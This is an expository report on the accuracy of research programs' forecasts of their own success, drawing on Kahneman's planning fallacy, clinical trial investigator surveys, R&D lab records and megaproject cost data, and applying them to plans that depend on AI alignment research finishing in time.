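# How well do ambitious research programs forecast their own success?

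## What counts as a research program's forecast of its own success?

A research program is an organized, funded effort by many people toward a stated technical or scientific goal that nobody yet knows how to reach, such as a practical fusion reactor or a cure for a particular cancer. The people who run such programs usually say what they will achieve and roughly when, because funders ask them to and other people have to plan around the answer. For about fifty years, psychologists and project management researchers have been comparing such statements with what happened afterwards.

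When a program's leaders announce that they will solve a problem within five years, a minister with a budget or a company whose next product depends on the result may have to decide how much to rely on that forecast. The leaders know far more about the work than the minister does, but they may be too close to it to judge it impartially. The decision matters especially in artificial intelligence, because some plans for building very powerful systems depend on alignment research finishing in time. This research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, and to check that they do.

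### The curriculum team

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman persuaded officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course in judgment and decision making. He assembled a team of experienced teachers, some of his psychology students, and Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development who was dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education, to write it. The project was much smaller than a research program, but the forecasting problem was the same.

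In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes asking each member of his team to write down privately how long it would take to get a finished draft to the ministry. The team had been meeting on Fridays for about a year and had completed a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. The estimates clustered around two years, ranging from one and a half to two and a half.

Kahneman then asked Fox how other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing had fared from the same stage onward. Fox knew of several. About 40 percent had never finished, and all the others he could recall had taken between seven and ten years. Kahneman asked how the present team compared with them, and Fox said it was a little below average. Yet Fox's own written estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, because he had not connected what he knew about other teams with the estimate for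 his own.

The team talked for a few minutes and carried on. The book took eight more years. By then Kahneman had left the team and the country, and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm. Nobody ever used the textbook. In an earlier telling, which the forum post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces from a 1993 article by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, no one disputed that Fox's numbers were relevant, but the team stopped discussing them.

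The team members took the inside view: they forecast from the details of their own case, such as the number of chapters left and the time the first ones had taken. Fox, when prompted, gave the outside view, a forecast from the record of similar cases. The teams he remembered formed a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to be informative. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in such a class, and here the base rate of failure was 40 percent. The delay factor is the actual duration divided by the forecast duration, here eight over two, or four.

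Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, called the general error the planning fallacy. People expect their own project to go better than similar past projects did, even when they know the record. Psychologists have since tested this in experiments. Part of the explanation is that planners leave out each possible mishap because it is unlikely, but there are many of them. If ten independent mishaps each have a 10 percent chance of delaying a project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

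The curriculum story is weak evidence. It is one case, the base rate came from one man's memory of a handful of teams, and Kahneman himself calls the close match between Fox's figures and the outcome a fluke. But even if Fox had remembered every project as taking twice as long as it did, the fastest team would have needed three and a half years, a year longer than the most pessimistic estimate in the room.

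### Choosing the class, and what to do with it

The quality of an outside view depends on its reference class, and there is rarely one obvious choice. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher predicting the sales of a new book, who could compare it with other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. A wider class provides more data but includes less similar books. The author's earlier books are a closer match, but the new book's sales may well fall outside their range.

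Some questions have hardly any reference class. One of their two examples is the date by which someone will find an effective cure for leukemia, which is the kind of forecast this report is about. They partly solve this by suggesting that projects with nothing technical in common may still be comparable in how far they overran, because the forces that make planning unrealistic are much the same everywhere. That is the reason for using delay factors and percentage overruns instead of years and dollars. This helps less with forecasting whether a program will succeed at all, which requires a record of attempts at comparably unsolved problems, including forgotten ones.

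A forecaster can take the outside view and still use what the insiders know. Kahneman and Tversky propose starting from the class average and moving toward the insider's estimate by a fraction that reflects how well such estimates have predicted past outcomes (roughly, the correlation between the two). If books of a given kind sell 4,000 copies on average, an editor expects 12,000, and the fraction is 0.6, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. For the curriculum team, one might take a class average of eight and a half years and the team's own estimate of two. The right fraction is unknown, but even 0.3 gives 8.5 + 0.3 × (2 − 8.5), or about six and a half years.

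### Forecasts, targets and aspirations

All of this assumes that the leaders' statement was a forecast, which it often wasn't. A forecast is what people expect to happen, a target is what they are planning for, and an aspiration is what they hope for. Only a forecast can be overconfident in the strict sense. McConnell's *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation* draws a similar distinction between an estimate, which is a prediction, and a target, which is a desirable objective. A company may badly need a new version ready for a trade show in May, but that need has no bearing on whether its engineers can finish it by then.

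People often fail to distinguish forecasts from other kinds of estimates, and not only when talking to outsiders. In *Communication of software cost estimates*, Jørgensen had 423 software developers estimate the hours for four tasks, then asked what they meant by "estimate". For 37 percent, it was the time they would need if they met no problems, or no major ones. Another 27 percent meant the most likely figure. Only 5 percent meant the median, the number they were as likely to exceed as not, and 22 percent either had trouble saying or meant something else. He also asked 42 software companies how likely they were to overrun their own estimates. For the more complex of two systems, 36 percent of the companies put the probability above 80 percent. If such a company overruns, it was not wrong about how long the work would take, because it expected to overrun, but a client who took its estimate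 as a forecast was.

In 2023, the AI company OpenAI announced a goal of solving the core problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. The goal was worded as a target, and missing a target does not by itself show that anyone was overconfident. But if similar programs meet one target in five, a person deciding how far to rely on the date should know that, whatever the leaders privately believed. Leaders who use a target to ask for money or permission are also inviting others to treat it as a forecast, so it seems fair to compare it with the outcome, provided one says whether it was stated as a target or a forecast.

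A stated forecast may also be insincere. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer replied that if they gave the true expected costs, "nothing would be built".

### Success, date, cost and benefit

A research program can misjudge whether it will succeed, when it will succeed, how much the work will cost, and whether success will bring the benefit that justified the effort. Flyvbjerg broadens the planning fallacy to cover all of these errors, defining it as a tendency to underestimate cost, schedule and risk and to overestimate benefits.

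The curriculum team did differently on each of these. Its members were right that they would finish the textbook, though more by luck than judgment, since none had considered failure. The project took four times as long as they had forecast. They had made no cost estimate, but the work went on for about six years longer than intended. The textbook brought no benefit. Someone who checked only whether the team had delivered it would rate the forecast as fully accurate.

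Another reason to separate success from timing is that a delay factor exists only for projects that finish. An average completion time for Fox's teams would be roughly eight or nine years, but it would leave out the 40 percent that never finished and so make the group look better than it was. It is safer to report the fraction that had finished by a given date, which for Fox's teams was none after six years and 60 percent after ten.

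### Holding the goal still

Unlike a weather forecaster, someone who forecasts a project can change the outcome to fit the forecast. Jørgensen, in *A Critique of How We Measure and Interpret the Accuracy*, gives the example of a software supplier who quotes 1,000 hours for a job and soon finds that this is far too low. The supplier can take the loss, or it can skimp on whatever the client is slow to notice, such as how easy the program will be to maintain, and finish in close to 1,000 hours, which would make the estimate look excellent. He also knew of a company that rewarded its project leaders for accurate estimates. The leaders raised their estimates and spent the spare hours polishing the product, and productivity fell.

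Goal substitution occurs when a program replaces its announced aim with an easier one and counts that as success. Research programs have more room to do this than software suppliers because their goals are vaguer. A program that set out to cure a disease may report ten years later that it has transformed our understanding of the disease. That may be true and valuable, but it isn't what the program said it would do.

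The starting point for judging a forecast can shift, as well as the goal. *Megaprojects and Risk* (2013), a study of very large construction projects, measured cost overruns on the Great Belt and Øresund links, two Scandinavian sea crossings. It reports that the links' managers wanted to leave out increases from design changes that politicians had approved, and to start from a later budget, drawn up after the project companies had taken charge. The book instead uses the estimate that existed at the decision to build. That must be the right choice for judging reliability, because people relied on that estimate when they decided. The managers' objection is reasonable as a complaint about blame, since nobody should answer for decisions made before they arrived.

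The choice of when to start the comparison can reverse the verdict. In *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects*, Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues (2012) found that 78 Dutch projects cost on average 16.5 percent more than the estimate at the formal decision to build. Split by phase, the projects had an average overrun of 19.7 percent before construction began and an average underrun of 4.5 percent during it. A comparison that starts at groundbreaking therefore makes Dutch builders look slightly too pessimistic.

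A scorer needs to record the forecast's original wording, date and test of success before looking at the result. A revised forecast counts as a new forecast. Changing course is good science when a program learns that its first goal made no sense, but the original forecast still counts as unmet.

### Scoring probabilities

Some forecasters state how sure they are, so their forecasts can be tested more precisely. They are well calibrated if events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70 percent of the events they give a 70 percent chance should happen. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give a range they are 98 percent sure contains an unknown quantity, the quantity typically falls outside the range more than 25 percent of the time, rather than the expected 2 percent. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception. They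 make the same kind of forecast repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, whereas the head of a ten-year program may get only one result in a career.

The usual summary measure also comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed scoring forecasts by their squared errors. The form now common is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. For yes-or-no events, Brier's original version gives twice this score.

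Suppose a laboratory estimates a 90 percent chance of finishing a prototype this year, an 80 percent chance of releasing a dataset and a 60 percent chance of signing an industrial partner. It finishes the prototype and signs the partner but doesn't release the dataset.

| Forecast | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Dataset | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
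| Partner | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.27** |

Guessing 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, slightly better than the laboratory did. But the laboratory's calibration looks fine, since its probabilities add up to 2.3 expected successes and two occurred. Its score is poor because its one miss was on a confident forecast. Three forecasts are too few to tell whether that was bad judgment or bad luck.

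Squaring the error encourages forecasters to report the probability they believe, because both exaggerated confidence and excessive caution worsen their expected score. A forecaster who believes in a 70 percent chance and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming certainty raises the expected score to 0.30, which is worse.

Most research programs never state a probability, and a single program makes too few large forecasts for anyone to check its calibration. One can instead pool many programs and measure how often their forecasts came true, but this again raises the problem of choosing a reference class.

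### The argument under test

Plans that rely on alignment research can be written out as an argument with three premises:

1. Alignment research will succeed by some date.
2. Dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that would let an AI system cause catastrophic harm if it were misaligned or if people misused it, will arrive after that date.
3. If alignment research succeeds before dangerous capabilities arrive, it is safe to go ahead.

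If all three are true, the plan is safe. The claim about alignment research is a program's forecast of its own success, or at least serves as one, so everything above applies to it. The claim about dangerous capabilities is mostly a forecast about other people's programs, and a delay in those programs helps. The plan needs alignment research to succeed before dangerous capabilities arrive. If alignment research is forecast to take four years and dangerous capabilities six, and both take twice as long, they arrive in years eight and twelve, and alignment research still comes first. If only alignment research takes twice as long, it arrives two years too late.

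The claim that success makes it safe to go ahead is easy to overlook, and goal substitution or missing benefits could make it false. Researchers might finish on time with a method that works on a simpler problem than the one they announced, or with one that developers find too expensive to use. "Success" in the first premise therefore has to mean achieving whatever would make going ahead safe. This is much more than a program promises when it says it will publish a method or pass a benchmark by a certain year.

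## How accurate are researchers' forecasts about their own projects?

Testing whether researchers are overconfident about their own work requires many projects whose leaders stated a probability of success at the start, and a clear rule for deciding whether each one succeeded. Clinical trials come closest to meeting these requirements. Before a trial begins, investigators usually enter it in a public registry and record how many patients they plan to recruit, when they plan to finish and the main result they will measure (the primary outcome). A single trial is much smaller than a research program, but its outcome is uncertain in advance, and there are thousands of trials to study.

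### Principal investigators and their trials

*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey sent to the principal investigators (the researchers in charge) of 4,443 trials that were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov between 2013 and 2017 and had not yet begun recruiting. The survey took about five minutes and went out within six and a half months of registration. It asked for the probability that the trial would show a statistically significant benefit on its primary outcome, that it would recruit all its planned patients, and that it would close by the date in the registry. Only 740 investigators (16.7 percent) answered. By June 2019, enough trials had progressed far enough to score 104 forecasts of the result, 281 of recruitment and 536 of the completion date.

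| Event | Mean forecast | Actual frequency | Brier score | Score if everyone had given the mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Full recruitment | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| On-time completion | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The investigators' forecasts of trial results had a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better, which is the same as always answering 50 percent. They did much worse on recruitment and timing. Benjamin and colleagues used registry records to estimate base rates of 54 percent for full recruitment and 27.3 percent for finishing on time. Forecasting those rates for every trial would have scored 0.26 on recruitment and 0.14 on timing.

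Even the 27.3 percent figure was too optimistic, because it came only from trials with a recorded completion date. It left out trials still running after their planned completion date, and the investigators' own sample included such trials.

The date in the registry may have been only a target, but the investigators also estimated in the survey how likely they were to meet it, and those estimates were forecasts. They could have said that they expected to be late, as many of Jørgensen's software companies did, but few said so. A third put the chance of finishing on time at 90 percent or more, and more than half were that sure of recruiting everyone.

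The scoring was also strict. A trial counted as a failure if it enrolled 99 of its 100 planned patients or closed a week late, so the table shows how often trials missed their targets but not by how much. However, the investigators were asked to predict success by the same criteria.

### Why the results were easier to forecast than the dates

A forecaster can be too optimistic on average and still correctly judge which projects are more likely to succeed. The usual measure of this ability is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen successful trial had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The investigators scored 0.76 for results, 0.64 for recruitment and 0.55 for timing. The margin of error on the timing figure includes 0.5.

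The last column of the table shows how the investigators would have scored if they had all given the group's average forecast. For the chance of a positive result, that average was 59.6 percent, which would have scored 0.27. The 104 investigators actually scored a little better, so the differences between their forecasts partly reflected real differences between their trials. On timing, the differences between forecasts made the score worse. Investigators who were nearly certain of finishing on time were hardly more likely to do so than those who had doubts, and their confident misses worsened the score considerably.

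Benjamin and colleagues did not test why this was so, but forecasting a trial's result takes quite different knowledge from forecasting its schedule. Whether a treatment works is already a fact when the trial begins, and the investigator has usually seen some evidence about it, perhaps from a smaller trial. That evidence is much better for some treatments than for others, so the forecasts of results varied widely. While 22 percent of investigators gave their trial at least a 90 percent chance of a positive result, 15 percent gave it 10 percent or less. Whether the trial finishes on time depends on events that haven't happened yet, such as how quickly patients come forward. Investigators at the start have little to go on except the plan, and because every trial has one, having a plan doesn't help them tell which trials will finish on time.

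Part of the gap may also come from comparing different trials. The 104 trials with known results were the ones that finished and reported soonest. When Benjamin and colleagues looked only at those trials, the forecasts of recruitment and timing were somewhat more accurate.

A funder choosing between two trials could therefore learn something from how hopeful each investigator is about the treatment, but almost nothing from how confident each is about finishing on time. However, the few investigators who thought recruitment or on-time completion very unlikely made more accurate forecasts than their more moderate colleagues, as one would expect when so few trials finish on time.

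Five out of six investigators didn't answer the survey, so those who did may not be representative. They had similar publication records to a random sample of 100 who didn't reply, and mostly ran similar trials, but they may still have differed in temperament. They also had no incentive to think hard. Nearly all of their answers were multiples of five, and many gave exactly 50 percent for the result, perhaps because they thought investigators should be neutral about their own trials. Others may have felt they should sound confident. That would make the survey a worse guide to what they privately believed, but people who exaggerate their confidence in a survey probably do the same with funders.

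Evidence from trials outside the survey suggests that at least the recruitment failures were typical. *What statistical methods are more appropriate for predicting recruitment* (2026) brings together several reviews of British trials. In the most recent, 37 percent of 379 publicly funded trials missed their recruitment target, and 20 percent had to lower the target along the way. In two earlier reviews, 44 percent of 151 trials and 69 percent of 114 missed their targets. The 57 percent in the investigators' sample falls within that range.

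### Industrial laboratories

Companies began recording such forecasts much earlier because they used them to decide which projects to fund. Meadows and Marquis (1968), in *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects*, collected data on 144 completed projects at five commercial laboratories, three of them in chemical companies. They took the initial estimates from forms staff filled in when each project was approved, and the actual costs from the accounts. Project leaders reported whether the work had succeeded.

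Two of the laboratories had estimated the probability that a project would yield the intended product (technical success) and the probability that the product would then succeed commercially. Meadows and Marquis grouped the projects at one of these, a chemical laboratory, by estimated probability and counted how many in each group had succeeded. Neither kind of estimate usefully separated the better projects from the worse.

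The other laboratory belonged to an equipment manufacturer that Mansfield and Brandenburg (1966) had already studied in *The Allocation, Characteristics, and Outcome of the Firm's Research and Development Portfolio*. They found that projects with higher estimates succeeded more often, but judged the relationship "too weak to permit very accurate predictions". Meadows and Marquis reused their data, so the two studies are not fully independent.

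This is weaker evidence than it looks. The chemical laboratory had few projects (only 20 for commercial success), so the study might not have detected even good forecasts. The study also covered only projects that the companies funded. If managers had already turned down the proposals with the poorest prospects, the estimates may have been most useful in that screening, which the study didn't measure. Similarly, a university that admits only students with high test scores will find that the scores predict little about which of them do well.

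The cost estimates were not much better. In the most accurate laboratory, they explained 25 percent of the variation in actual project costs, even after Meadows and Marquis applied the best straight-line correction. Such a correction removes a consistent bias, so if every project costs twice its estimate, doubling the estimates fixes them. It can't help when one project costs half its estimate and the next costs triple. At a second chemical laboratory, 38 percent of projects came in at or under their estimate, while a quarter cost more than 2.4 times their estimate. Thomas (1971), in *Some Evidence on the Accuracy of Forecasts for R & D Projects*, also reported that existing evidence showed cost estimates to be extremely inaccurate.

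The second laboratory's overruns depended on who had proposed the project. Projects proposed by customers cost on average 1.27 times their estimates, those from the marketing department 2.02 times, and those from the laboratory's own scientists 2.20 times. Meadows and Marquis suggest that customers mostly wanted modifications to existing products, whereas the scientists proposed harder technical problems. If so, the estimates were least accurate for the work that was most like research. The scientists may also have been fonder of their own ideas. In *Managerial Differences in Assessing Probabilities of Technical Success for R&D Projects*, Rubenstein and Schröder (1977) found that an assessor's relationship to a project and rank in the organization both helped explain the probability of success the assessor gave it.

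Some reports are more favorable. For *The validity of subjective probability of success forecasts*, Souder (1969) ran an experiment at the research laboratories of Monsanto, a chemical company, in which he repeatedly asked people how likely the same projects were to succeed. For certain types of project, changes in these probabilities over time predicted eventual success or failure, and gave better early warning than several status measures that managers commonly used.

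This fits the other findings better than it may seem to. Suppose one manager gives every new project an 80 percent chance of success and another gives every new project 50 percent. These opening forecasts reflect the managers' habits more than the projects' prospects. But if the first manager's forecast drops to 60 percent after six months, the same habitual optimism is in both numbers, so the drop probably reflects something that went wrong. Souder's result is therefore a reason to ask the same people the same question several times, and to pay more attention to how their forecasts change than to how high they are.

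Balthasar (1978), in *Calling the shots in R&D*, argued from the experience of the Swiss drug company Sandoz that subjective probabilities can give a reliable estimate of success five to ten years ahead, a much longer horizon than any in the survey of trial investigators. But this is one company's experience, and companies that like a forecasting method are more likely to publish than those that have given up on it.

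### Effect sizes in trial protocols

Clinical trial protocols provide another way to score researchers' expectations, without a survey. Before a trial starts, its designers calculate how many patients it needs based on an assumed effect size, which they record in the protocol. After the trial, anyone can compare the assumed effect with the observed one.

Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2011), in *Optimism bias leads to inconclusive results*, compared researchers' expectations with the results of 359 large, late-stage trials of cancer treatments run under the US National Cancer Institute. Only 17 percent had effects that matched the researchers' expectations. Zakeri and colleagues (2018), in *'Optimism bias' in contemporary national clinical trial network phase III trials*, made a similar comparison for 130 of the institute's trials published between 2007 and 2017, and found that 9.8 percent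 had an effect at least as large as the protocol had assumed. If the assumed effects had been as likely to be too low as too high, about half of the trials would have reached them.

Cancer trials often report a hazard ratio, the rate at which patients die or relapse on the new treatment divided by the rate on the old one, so lower is better. In the recent trials that found no significant benefit, the observed ratio was typically 1.32 times the one researchers had assumed. If they had assumed a ratio of 0.70, a 30 percent reduction in the death rate, they would have observed about 0.92, an 8 percent reduction. In the trials that found a significant benefit, the observed ratio was typically only 1.07 times the assumed one, but this is partly circular, because a trial needs a fairly large observed effect to reach significance.

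Zakeri and colleagues concluded that optimism had declined, since the corresponding figures for the older trials were 1.86 and 1.34. The comparison isn't exact, because Djulbegovic and colleagues had divided their trials into inconclusive and conclusive ones, and a trial can show conclusively that a treatment doesn't help. But a smaller share of the newer trials reached the assumed effect.

The same pattern appears outside cancer. Jansen, Groenwold and Dekkers (2025), in *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism*, examined 50 trials in various medical fields that a Dutch ethics committee had approved between 2015 and 2018. Measured in standard deviations of the outcome, the median assumed effect was 0.60 and the median observed effect was 0.43. In 80% of the trials, the assumed effect was larger than the observed one. The committee's job included checking the planned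 number of patients, but it had asked for a justification of the assumed effect in only three comments.

The assumed effect may not be a forecast, although the analysis so far treats it as one. Benjamin and colleagues point out that researchers may assume a large effect because they know they can't recruit enough patients to detect a small one. For a simple trial with two equal groups and the conventional 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of a significant result if the assumed effect is real), each group needs about 15.7/*d*² patients, where *d* is the assumed effect in standard deviations. That is 44 patients per group if *d* is 0.60, but 85 if it is 0.43. A team that can recruit only 90 patients therefore has an incentive to assume 0.60, because assuming 0.43 would require 170 patients and the trial couldn't go ahead.

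Others may have written down the smallest effect that would matter to patients, which is closer to a target than a forecast. It is often hard to tell whether a figure is a target or a forecast, because 46 percent of the Dutch protocols gave no source for the figure and 64.6 percent of the recent American ones gave no rationale for its size.

The survey of investigators suggests that the objection is partly right. Someone who fully believed the effect assumed in a trial with 80 percent power would put the chance of a positive result at 80 percent. The investigators' average estimate was 60 percent, so many of them seem to have doubted the effects their protocols assumed. They were still too optimistic, since 43 percent of the trials had a positive result. The comparison is rough because the trials surely varied in power, but it implies that assumed effects make investigators look more optimistic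 than they are.

Whatever the motive, if the true effect is 0.43, a trial with 44 patients per group has about a 52 percent chance of a significant result instead of 80 percent.

In the Dutch sample, protocols that drew on pilot data showed little or no overestimation, and neither did trials with an industry sponsor. These groups were small, and companies may have had better treatments to test. But it makes sense that a team's assumptions would be more accurate when it has already measured something similar, because that leaves less room for wishful thinking.

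### Funders' forecasts of grants

Funders, who are a step removed from the work, also have to predict what researchers will achieve. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, asks its staff to attach predictions to the grants they recommend, for example that a grantee has a 70 percent chance of having staff in two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that the staff had made 2,850 such predictions by March 2022 and had scored 743 of them as true or false. The table groups those 743 by stated probability.

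| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | 86 | 17% |
| Over 20%, up to 40% | 133 | 33% |
| Over 40%, up to 60% | 251 | 53% |
| Over 60%, up to 80% | 224 | 67% |
| Over 80%, up to 90% | 41 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 63% |

The staff's predictions were well calibrated, and far better calibrated than the trial investigators'. The exception was the highest group, which has only eight predictions. The staff were only modestly good at telling which predictions would come true. Their Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every prediction a 50% chance. Prieto notes that they usually spent seconds or minutes on each prediction.

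The two groups faced different tasks, so the gap between them may not mean that funders are more realistic than researchers. The trial investigators answered set questions about whether their own plans would succeed. Open Philanthropy's staff chose what to predict, and could choose things they felt able to judge. They also made many predictions each and could see charts of their past calibration, whereas each investigator made one forecast per question about one trial. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap.

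The staff also scored most of their own predictions, so they may sometimes have scored ambiguous outcomes in their own favor. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring. Surprisingly, Prieto found no clear loss of accuracy at longer horizons, and suggests that people avoided long-range questions when the answer looked too uncertain.

Public science funders could collect the same kind of record. Wu's *Predicting Progress* describes a 2023 pilot by the Federation of American Scientists in which 20 experts each reviewed one of five life science proposals and estimated the probability that it would reach two milestones. Some experts found the exercise more useful than ordinary peer review, and some felt they were guessing. The pilot tested the procedure and did not compare the estimates with outcomes, so it can't show which experts were right.

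### Outside experts

If involvement in a project makes people overconfident, experts with no stake in it should do better. For *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (2021), Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 cancer specialists about trials in their own fields. On average, the specialists gave the trials a 34 percent chance of a positive result, and 40 percent of the trials had one. They were too pessimistic by 6 points, while the principal investigators had been too optimistic by 16. But the specialists were barely better than chance at telling which trials would succeed (AUC 0.52), and their average Brier score of 0.29 was worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50 percent every time.

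Forecasts were more accurate in a later experiment. In *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023) collected 1,217 forecasts on 25 cancer trials from 148 experts. The experts were well calibrated, scored 0.21 to 0.22, and had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.73, nearly as high as the principal investigators had for their own trials. Half of the experts had first practiced on five completed trials with feedback, but this made no difference, perhaps because five trials are too few to learn much from.

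Averaging several people's forecasts is a more dependable way to improve them. In the survey of 137 specialists, averaging lowered the score from 0.29 to 0.25. Kimmelman, Mandel and Benjamin (2023) reviewed five studies of this kind in *Predicting clinical trial results* and concluded that individual experts' forecasts are often uninformative, but that their combined forecasts often give some information about which trials will succeed. The effect can be large in other fields. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, 208 academic experts forecast how various incentives would affect people's effort at a task, and the average forecast beat 96 percent of the individual ones.

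These comparisons suggest that outsiders are less optimistic than insiders, but the two groups judged different trials. The outsiders were judging cancer treatments, whereas only 12 of the investigators' 104 trials with known results were about cancer. A better test would ask both groups about the same trials. Benjamin and colleagues cite one study that did this, on neurology trials, and it found no sign that co-investigators expected more of the treatments than independent experts did. Though only one study, it is the most direct test, and it counts against the idea that personal involvement explains most of the optimism about results. It leaves open whether involvement explains the much larger errors about recruitment and timing.

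Outsiders can be badly overconfident too. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked 138 experts about a project repeating well-known experiments on cancer in mice. On average, the experts gave the repeat experiments a 75 percent chance of again finding a statistically significant effect, but none of the first five did. Five experiments is a small sample, and because all of them failed, any pessimistic forecaster would have looked skillful. Critics have also questioned whether the repeats were faithful to the originals. Still, the experts who worked closest to an experiment's topic were, if anything, more confident that its result would hold up, and so less accurate.

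## How late and over budget do large technical projects run?

The builders of a railway or a fighter aircraft usually know they can reach their goal eventually, so they mostly forecast time and money. Their record shows how far forecasts miss even when success is hardly in doubt. A clinical trial, by contrast, can fail however well the investigators plan it, because the treatment may not work.

### Weapons programs

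Some of the earliest measurements came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, Marshall and Meckling (1962) compared the earliest and latest estimates of unit production cost for 22 aircraft and missiles. (Meadows and Marquis later cited the sample size as 26.) On average, the latest estimate was 6.5 times the earliest, and for one missile it was more than 57 times. Part of the increase came from inflation and from the Air Force buying fewer units than planned, which makes each one more expensive. Two analysts separately corrected for both effects and got averages of 3.2 and 2.4.

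Technical experts then rated how large an advance each system had attempted.

| Technical advance | Systems | Mean cost factor, first analyst | Mean cost factor, second analyst | Range, second analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.0 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.6–2.8 |
| Large | 10 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 0.8–7.0 |

Cargo planes and tankers had the smallest overruns. They usually didn't need to fly as fast or as far as existing bombers, and they often used engines from other aircraft. Missiles of the period, by contrast, needed computers that could steer them without a person on board. Marshall and Meckling believed that estimators priced the planned design fairly well, and that most of the error came from later changes to it. A more ambitious design leaves more room for such changes. For example, engineers might plan a guidance system weighing a few hundred pounds and end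 up with one that weighed a ton.

This trend matters for research programs because their goals are at the ambitious end of the table or beyond it. Even the "large" advances were mostly attempts to build useful equipment from tested ideas. Marshall and Meckling left out basic research, such as the work that led to the transistor, and did not think it was any easier to predict. The errors also varied more as ambition grew. By the second analyst's figures, no system that attempted a small advance cost more than twice its estimate, while some ambitious systems came in under their estimates and one cost seven times its estimate.

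The data are old and messy, and the experts rated the systems afterward, when they may have known which ones had run into trouble. Most military contracts also reimbursed whatever the contractor spent, which rewarded low bids. But that was true of military projects generally, so it doesn't easily explain why the estimates were worst for the most ambitious ones. The errors may have risen even more steeply with ambition than the data show, because the earliest surviving estimates for three of the ambitious systems dated from late in development, when estimates are more accurate.

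Schedules slipped less than costs grew. The ten systems with usable records became operational an average of two years late, and their delay factors ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, with a mean of 1.5. Most systems fell short of their intended performance in some respect, but usually not by much. The military punished contractors more for poor performance than for lateness or overspending, so contractors usually let the schedule and budget slip when a project ran into trouble.

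Late projects also tend to go over budget, although in principle a manager can spend more to finish sooner. In *The weapons acquisition process*, Peck and Scherer (1962) studied 12 weapons programs and 7 commercial developments in detail and found that programs with longer delays tended to have larger cost overruns. Williamson's review of research on defense purchasing cites a correlation of 0.57 between delays and overruns in weapons programs. The same technical problems probably cause both.

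Estimates may have improved since the 1950s. A RAND study of 1960s weapons found that costs exceeded estimates by about as much as in the 1950s for comparable programs, and by somewhat less for less ambitious ones. For the 1970s, *Acquisition Policy Effectiveness* (Dews, Smith and colleagues, 1979) reported typical cost growth of about 20 percent and schedule slips of just over 10 percent. Some of that improvement may only reflect measuring from later estimates, since Marshall and Meckling looked for the earliest ones they could find.

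### Flyvbjerg's database

Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues at Oxford have collected records of more than 16,000 projects. In a summary of their book *How Big Things Get Done* for the Next Big Idea Club, Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that nearly 48 percent of these projects finished on budget, 8.5 percent finished on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits.

As in the survey of clinical trials, a near miss counts as a miss. The percentages also depend on the mix of projects. *Megaprojects* (Flyvbjerg, Cato Institute) reports that nine out of ten megaprojects go over budget, compared with about half of the projects in the wider database. Almost half of the projects in that database are IT projects, many of them small. Averages for each type of project are more informative. Those below come from *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and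 Christodoulou, 2026), which compares the costs of 11,011 projects of 23 types, adjusted for inflation.

| Project type | Projects | Mean actual cost ÷ estimate | More than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 1.39 | 27% |
| Defense | 115 | 1.52 | 20% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 1.60 | 42% |
| IT | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 55% |
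| Olympic Games | 21 | 2.57 | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 3.33 | 52% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the differences to modularity. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, whereas engineers design most nuclear plants for a particular site. The team's statistical test is weak because they labeled the four best-performing types as modular after seeing the pattern in the results. But the explanation is plausible, and it adds to Marshall and Meckling's. Nuclear power is an old technology and its projects still cost more than twice their estimates on average, so a mature technology doesn't guarantee accurate estimates if each project is nearly a new design. A research program has both problems, because its goal is new and it usually has to reach that goal only once.

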